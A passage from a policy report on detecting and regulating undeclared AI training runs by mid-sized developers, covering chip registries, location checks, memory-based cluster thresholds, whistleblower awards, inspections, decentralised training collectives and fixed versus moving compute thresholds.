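| Memory threshold | Owners register clusters with a lot of memory as well as fast ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Officials visit suspected sites | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are Rahman's own judgements, not measurements. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty that most of the measures would support, and some of the measures would be harder to introduce without that treaty. Rahman also considered capping internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic but recommends neither, because a cap would be an extreme burden on everybody else and monitoring would hardly work at all.

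A registry helps against distributed training because spreading out a run wastes compute, and the developer has to get extra chips to make up for it. Location checks build on the registry. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. If many chips stopped responding at once, that would also alert the authority.

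Nvidia has started to do something like this on its own. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Those chips probably make up around 1% of the world's AI compute.

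Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor, or one building from the next.

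Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Both the act and Nvidia's requirement are aimed at smuggling, so neither would register chips that an American start-up buys and uses in the United States.

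The bigger gap is in the chips people already own. Rahman says location checks can't be added to existing chips unless they already have suitable firmware (built-in control software), so the gap will last as long as those chips do. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a registry began would make up only about 6% of total computing capacity three years later. But the number of old chips would hardly have fallen, and a 120-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 0.01% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. A registry would have to be almost complete to rule out a run of that size.

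It would also show who has a chip and roughly where, but not what the chip is doing. The regulator would still have to group owners, as with the cloud reports, and ask them what their chips are doing. Chips that counted their own operations would help more. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Counting memory as well as speed

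Cluster thresholds so far have been based only on chip speed. But the memory at a site limits the size of the model it can hold during training, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster of these chips can stay under a speed threshold and still be more useful for training than regulators intended.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore amended the draft treaty. Members would now have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered sites. In a later paper, Rahman puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both say the developer would need about five times as many sites.

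An extra 50% in cost wouldn't stop a rich individual. The additional sites matter more, because each needs a building, a delivery and someone to install the machines, which gives other people more chances to notice. Rahman accepts that the threshold makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible.

The burden depends on how well the threshold keeps pace with the hardware on the market. Rahman points out that research workstations and standard servers with 640 gigabytes of memory would fall well below it. That was true of the H100 generation, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes and is also faster than 16 H100s. Under the treaty, a university laboratory that bought one would have to register it as a cluster.

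A legislature that wanted a looser limit than the treaty's could keep MIRI's ratio of 80 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent. With a speed limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents, for example, the memory limit would be 80,000 gigabytes.

### Paying people who report

Every extra site brings in more people to install and repair equipment, which quickly raises the chance that at least one of them will talk. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten people, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300.

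That calculation overstates the regulator's chance of detecting a run, because someone who installs servers in one building may not know what they are for, and people who work for the same boss tend to stay silent for the same reasons. The effect is also weaker for runs just above a low threshold, which need fewer sites and are the ones intermediate actors can most easily afford.

Rewards should make each person more willing to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Its programme has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade, according to the IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. That bill would copy the programme for export controls.

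The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security use money from the penalties to pay the same shares to people who report illegal chip exports. A House committee approved its own version in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In June it was waiting in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). It isn't one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill.

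Inside information would help prove violations as well as detect them. According to an article in Lawfare, exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and the bureau is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that the company knew. An employee with the emails can show what a manager knew, which a satellite image can't. The article also describes how an outside research firm, TechInsights, noticed that a Huawei chip seemed to come from TSMC's factories. By the time TSMC reported it, millions of chips had gone to China.

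The bill covers only exports, so someone who reported an undeclared training run by an American company using legally bought chips would receive nothing. Rahman wants a parallel programme for such reports, but if awards are a share of the penalty, small penalties limit them. At 10–30% of the penalty, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000, possibly less than a year's pay for an AI engineer who might never work in the industry again. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so under its rules a report of a single SB 53 violation would earn nothing. A fine of €15 million under the EU act would support an award of €1.5 million to €4.5 million.

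Awards of this kind also fail when the authority can't collect. An insider who exposes a criminal group or a bankrupt start-up might get no money, though regulators most need help finding these actors. A fixed reward from public funds would solve this problem. The US State Department already pays fixed rewards for information about terrorists.

Rahman rates awards low against states because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another country's secret project, or protect them afterwards. The burden on private actors is very low. Officials would have to sort through some worthless tips, but the system needs no new hardware.

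### Short-notice inspections of private sites

An inspection can establish what a building contains, and records at one site may lead inspectors to others. Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, since a run may be able to continue without one of them.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" audits as one way to track exported chips. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that visits have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. This seems right for dishonest owners, but predictable audits still catch poor record-keeping, which may be the more common problem.

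Random visits would do little to find unknown sites. Rahman cites as a precedent 18 inspections a year by the United States and Russia at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Eighteen was the yearly maximum for each side under the New START treaty, and the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Eighteen random visits among the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts would cover fewer than one in 500. Inspectors need a lead from a customer report, a registry or a whistleblower.

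Inspectors may also need a warrant to enter private sites, a problem that doesn't arise at missile bases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge can grant one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence against that particular business. The agency can get it before arriving, so the visit can still be a surprise. The court has exempted a few closely regulated trades, including gun dealing and mining, but data centres aren't among them. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires a warrant when an owner refuses international inspectors.

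European officials have more experience of surprise visits to companies. The European Commission makes them in competition cases and can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for obstructing one.

A data centre usually holds machines belonging to many customers, most of whom are not suspects. An inspector investigating one customer might see another's trade secrets or interrupt its service. Rahman rates the burden of inspections as low, which is probably fair if visits are rare and follow a specific lead.

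### Collectives with nobody to answer for them

An open collective would escape most of these measures without trying to hide. Its volunteers don't rent from a cloud provider, and their home graphics cards would fall far below a cluster threshold. A structuring offence requires intent to avoid a report, and the volunteers may never have heard of the rule. A project that recruits strangers has to advertise, so the regulator can probably learn about the run from the project's website, but would still have no one to hold to the reporting duty.

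American courts have dealt with similar groups in finance, with mixed results. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, a collective that ran a trading platform through software and its members' votes. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and in June 2023 a judge ruled that the collective counted as a person under the law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close. But in November 2024 an appeals court considered Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments, and ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unchangeable software because nobody could own it.

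A group that makes decisions is easier to hold responsible than software that runs by itself. New York's law already covers groups of people acting in concert, so it might reach a collective whose members vote on what to train. To avoid disputes over which member must file, legislators could assign the duty by role, first to whoever runs the coordinating software, then to whoever controls the project's funds, and then to any contributor above a set share of the compute, which would exempt a volunteer with one graphics card.

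If nobody filled any of those roles, the duty could fall on the company that hosts the finished model for download. Before publishing a large model, the host could ask for the number of parameters and training tokens and estimate the training compute with the six-operations rule of thumb. The report would come too late to affect the training, but the regulator would still learn of the model before most people could download it, provided the collective used a host that complied with the law.

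## Whether oversight should concentrate on intermediate actors

Frontier companies are few and already have reporting duties, while states call for treaties, export controls or intelligence. A reporting rule might therefore have the most left to achieve among intermediate actors. An overseer who decides to concentrate on them is relying on four premises:

1. Distributed training lets these actors do large runs that they couldn't do before.
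2. A reporting rule can deter them from hiding those runs.
3. The runs would be dangerous if nobody knew about them.
4. Further effort does more good on them than on anyone else.

The case holds only if all four premises are true. If each has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the case has about a 24% chance of holding.

### How far decentralised runs have got

Distributed training lets an actor pool chips from many places, but it doesn't reduce the compute a run needs, and usually increases it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight harmed the model as much as cutting its training compute by a third. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 participants suggests the run would need six times the compute. Distributed training therefore helps an actor who can't afford the chips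 only if other people lend theirs.

People have begun to lend them. The largest decentralised run to finish so far appears to be Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
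| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but only half the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and a twentieth of the EU threshold. Renting enough H100s to do the same work would cost about $1 million, which even a small actor might be able to afford.

The model's quality is more impressive than its size. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared it with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in ordinary data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1, but it did a few points worse than Meta's model on two tests of common sense. Because the data and training recipes differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of decentralisation, but it weakens the earlier suspicion that decentralised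 models are bound to be poor. LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, though, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024.

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the Covenant run without approval. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of that hardware at about $50 an hour, or $144,000 for 120 days, and says almost nobody can take part on those terms. Cruz's company is building a rival system, but the arithmetic is fair. Import AI counts about 20 participants, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70. Both could be right, since participants came and went. On either count, an authority would have had to deal with a few dozen owners of expensive servers and the company that organised them, rather than thousands of people lending home computers.

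Later projects have announced bigger models without training them for long. Cruz's team stopped Orion-100B after about two days because of the cost. BlockEden.xyz reports that after Covenant AI left the network that hosted its run, the network's remaining developers announced a trillion-parameter run. The network's releases since then have been smaller. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* has 10 billion parameters, and greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned successor whose parameters were still random. An overseer should judge such announcements mainly by the compute behind them, not the parameter counts.

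In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year and were still about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the internet could probably carry the traffic, but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It uses two older networks to estimate how far they might get. Folding@home at its peak could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, which is worth about $30 billion, could do 3 × 10^27.

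If the compute used in the largest decentralised training run grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass the EU threshold in spring 2027. But it grew about fivefold a year between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and at that pace it would pass the threshold in early 2028. There has been no new record for nine months, which fits the slower estimate better, although a single well-funded project could speed up growth.

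Intermediate actors are working on larger models by ordinary means. In August 2026 the non-profit Open Athena began training Marin, a 535-billion-parameter model, on 18 trillion tokens. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the compute (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so the run requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The Marin team had grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in Europe.

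Donated or rented chips and public computers currently help intermediate actors more than decentralised training does. This makes oversight easier, because a donor, public computing centre or cloud provider knows who is using its chips. Decentralised training may even help the largest companies more than it helps intermediate actors, since those companies have the most sites to connect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a training run across many sites that together draw 10 gigawatts, far more than any intermediate actor could buy.

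### How much of the risk a rule would deter

Many intermediate actors meet the deterrence condition because they have investors, customers or a cloud contract to lose. But the share of actors a rule deters can be much larger than the share of risk it reduces.

Suppose the tier has 90 start-ups that each pose one unit of risk, and ten criminal groups or secretive individuals that each pose nine. A rule that deters only the start-ups, but all of them, would deter 90% of the actors and remove half the risk. The regulator would see high compliance rates and could easily conclude that little remained to be done.

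Reporting by start-ups still matters because a well-meaning company can release a dangerous model through carelessness, and a report gives the regulator a chance to ask what testing the company has done.

A demanding rule could also shrink the share it reaches. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that attempts to control AI development could, like the war on drugs, drive much of the work out of sight. If 20 of the 90 start-ups hid instead of complying, the rule would reach only 70 of the 180 units, or 39%. The warning applies mostly to licences and bans. A short notification takes so little effort that few start-ups would hide to avoid it, which is a reason to keep the duties on this tier light.

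### What a hidden run adds to models anyone can download

Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. In late 2026 people can already do a great deal with very strong downloadable models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match closed models' scores, and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the usual gap at about four months.

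A group that wanted a general-purpose model for a crime would therefore have little reason to spend $20 million on a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP. The run might well produce a good model, since training methods keep improving, but it would take skilled engineers and several months, and the model would probably be worse than one the group could download for free.

Moonshot did try to make the download less useful to criminals. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before release. It did this by removing hacking data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%. Anyone who downloads the new model still gets far more hacking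 ability than the public had a few months earlier.

The comparison with downloadable models looks different for the companies that make them, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which would count as intermediate actors on most estimates of their resources. The first developer to publish a stronger model increases what everyone can do, while developers that only match it add little. Most of the tier's general-purpose risk therefore comes from a handful of companies at the top. These companies announce their models and look for customers, so the overseer can find them without a search. A report during training would give governments weeks or months to prepare for a release, but it wouldn't stop it.

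Downloadable chatbots are also a poor baseline for judging specialised models, which can be dangerous in one field with much less compute. Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Renting H100s for a run of that size costs about $210,000, which a small actor could afford. An overseer who worries mainly about biological models therefore gains little by concentrating on the intermediate tier. A low threshold for particular kinds of data would work better, and the overseer would have to check in each field whether a public model could already do what the specialised model does.

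Further training on public weights causes a related difficulty. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in what Moonshot did afterwards, including much more reinforcement learning. Another developer could start from the same published weights, and a rule that counted only that developer's own compute would count a small run even if the result was a very capable model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators count more of the later training and take into account the models a developer builds on. That would bring more intermediate actors under the rule, including many who are only adapting a model for hospital records or customer service.

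The supply of strong public models may not last, either. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if the companies that now publish weights stop doing so. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If publication stopped, people would keep the models they already had, but those models would fall further behind the frontier each month. After a year or two, an intermediate actor could use a secret training run to build a more capable model than any available for download.

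Even then, an authority could still act after the training run. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open model at scale still takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters that cost more than most actors can afford. A criminal who wants to run thousands of copies at once has to rent or buy those chips, and a provider may notice. One copy on a single server would be much harder to find, and if a network ran models across many volunteers' machines, there might be nobody the authority could order to stop.

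### Where further effort does the most good

The opposing view is that frontier companies and states hold most of the compute and therefore pose most of the risk. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because fast memory, which can make up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, makes those chips too expensive for most developers. Heim and Pilz's point about the small number of frontier companies supports this view. Transformer added that future models would probably need ten times the compute, so anyone training one in secret would have more compute to hide. If the worst dangers come from the most capable models, concentrating on intermediate actors would divert oversight from those dangers.

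Supporters of concentrating oversight on intermediate actors can reply that existing laws already cover frontier companies. Having another regulator read the same company's safety framework may change nothing, so regulators might achieve a good deal more by contacting start-ups that have never dealt with one.

A worked example can test that reply. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose frontier companies pose 100 units of risk and intermediate actors pose 10, and that oversight could remove 60% of the first and 50% of the second by changing what those actors do. The possible gains are then:

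frontier companies: 100 × 60% = 60

intermediate actors: 10 × 50% = 5

Starting from nothing, an overseer should obviously begin with the frontier companies. But suppose existing rules have already secured 90% of the 60 units. Only 6 remain, against 5 for intermediate actors, so the two are almost equal. Small changes to the assumptions can then reverse the order:

| Assumption changed | Remaining gain from frontier companies | Remaining gain from intermediate actors | Larger gain |
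|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | Frontier |
| Existing rules have secured 95% | 3 | 5 | Intermediate |
| Existing rules have secured 50% | 30 | 5 | Frontier |
| Oversight could remove only 40% of frontier risk | 4 | 5 | Intermediate |
| Intermediate actors pose 15 units of risk | 6 | 7.5 | Intermediate |
| Oversight could remove 70% of intermediate risk | 6 | 7 | Intermediate |
| Downloads already account for 70% of intermediate risk | 6 | 1.5 | Frontier |

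With the other estimates held fixed, intermediate actors would come out ahead if existing rules have secured more than about 92% of the frontier gain, if intermediate actors pose more than 12 units of risk, or if oversight could remove more than 60% of that risk. Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a few percentage points, so the difference between 6 and 5 is too small to settle where the money should go.

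The comparison depends most on how much of the possible gain at frontier companies existing rules have already secured. An estimate of 90% looks much too high. A company can file every report without changing what it does, so the share of reports filed doesn't show how much risk has been removed. Enforcement is also weak in California and has barely begun in the EU. At 50%, which still seems generous, the remaining gain from frontier companies is 30 units, six times the 5 units from intermediate actors.

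The comparison also leaves out cost. Suppose the regulator would have to spend $60 million on resident inspectors and technical staff to get 30 more units from frontier companies, or half a unit per million dollars. If customer reports from cloud providers could get 4 of the 5 intermediate units for $4 million, they would yield one unit per million and should come first. The last intermediate unit, from actors who train on their own hardware under false names, might cost $20 million, and the regulator would gain much more by spending that on the frontier companies.

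The same calculation can be applied to states. A rival state might pose 80 units of risk, but if a reporting rule could change only 1% of its behaviour, the gain would be 0.8 units. This is a reason to use other instruments on states, such as diplomacy or export controls, which may reduce a large risk that a reporting rule would barely reduce.

On this evidence, an overseer shouldn't concentrate on intermediate actors, but should still fund the cheapest measures that reach them, especially those that use records companies already keep. Any of three developments would justify shifting more effort to these actors: a decentralised training run above 10^25 FLOP, an end to strong open releases, or good evidence that reporting had changed how frontier companies behave.

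### Fixed and moving thresholds

The intermediate tier's caseload also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is fixed, more developers come under the rule each year as compute gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed the European and American thresholds. They projected that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically accounted for about 90% of training compute.

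The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns count all models released by the end of each year, and the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
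| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. It also gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. Forecasting to 2028 is harder. The share of compute that they assign to training released models looks high compared with Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending, and a lower share would mean fewer models. But Kumar and Manning's data leave out many less prominent models. They also warn that the forecast isn't a count of models under the EU act, which doesn't apply to models that developers offer only outside the EU but may cover companies that modify someone else's model.

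These figures also count models, but an overseer needs to know the number of developers. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list averaged about 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers, and the interval of 103 to 306 models would correspond to roughly 37 to 111 developers. Only about a dozen developers could train at the frontier, so most of those above the EU's threshold in 2028 would be intermediate actors, whether or not the Commission chose to concentrate on them.

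A moving threshold would have nearly the opposite effect. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. If the largest run were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would start at 5 × 10^25, and a run of that size costs roughly $90 million to $100 million in rented H100s. If the largest run then grew fivefold in a year, the rule would start at 2.5 × 10^26, or about $440 million to $520 million at the same prices. Almost every intermediate actor would then fall below the threshold. The regulator's caseload would stay at about 15 new models a year, which a small office could handle more easily, but a model that was dangerous enough to report one year could be exempt the next.

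Fixed thresholds avoid that but cover more and more ordinary firms. Hyperdimensional points out that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare those firms will miss smaller models that have become as capable as the old large ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed the rising numbers by covering a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As compute got cheaper, the price test would gradually have exempted runs just above the compute threshold. With 8-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 FLOP already costs about $100 million. But chip prices can also rise, as they did in the winter of 2025–26, and a price test would then bring some runs back under the rule even though the models hadn't changed.

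A regulator could use a fixed threshold to require a short notification and a moving one to require testing, security and incident reports. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for 2028 is about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP, of which 15 are near the frontier. If a full review took the regulator 1,000 hours and a notification took 20, reviewing all 48 models would take 48,000 hours. Reviewing 15 and reading notifications for the other 33 would take 15,660 hours, about a third as many, and the regulator would still know who had trained those 33.

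Developers would need to know in advance which duties applied to them. Kumar and Manning's version therefore bases the threshold for all training in a period, such as three months, on the largest model that exists at the start of that period. Companies often don't publish how big their models are, so the regulator would depend on accurate reports from the frontier companies to set the threshold for everyone else.

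Decentralised projects limit how low the fixed threshold can usefully be set. Epoch AI observes that if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres, regulation can only affect models too large for these projects to train. In 2026, the projects could train models using up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. If a project ever matched Folding@home at its peak, that limit would rise to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would need another way to learn about runs between those two figures.
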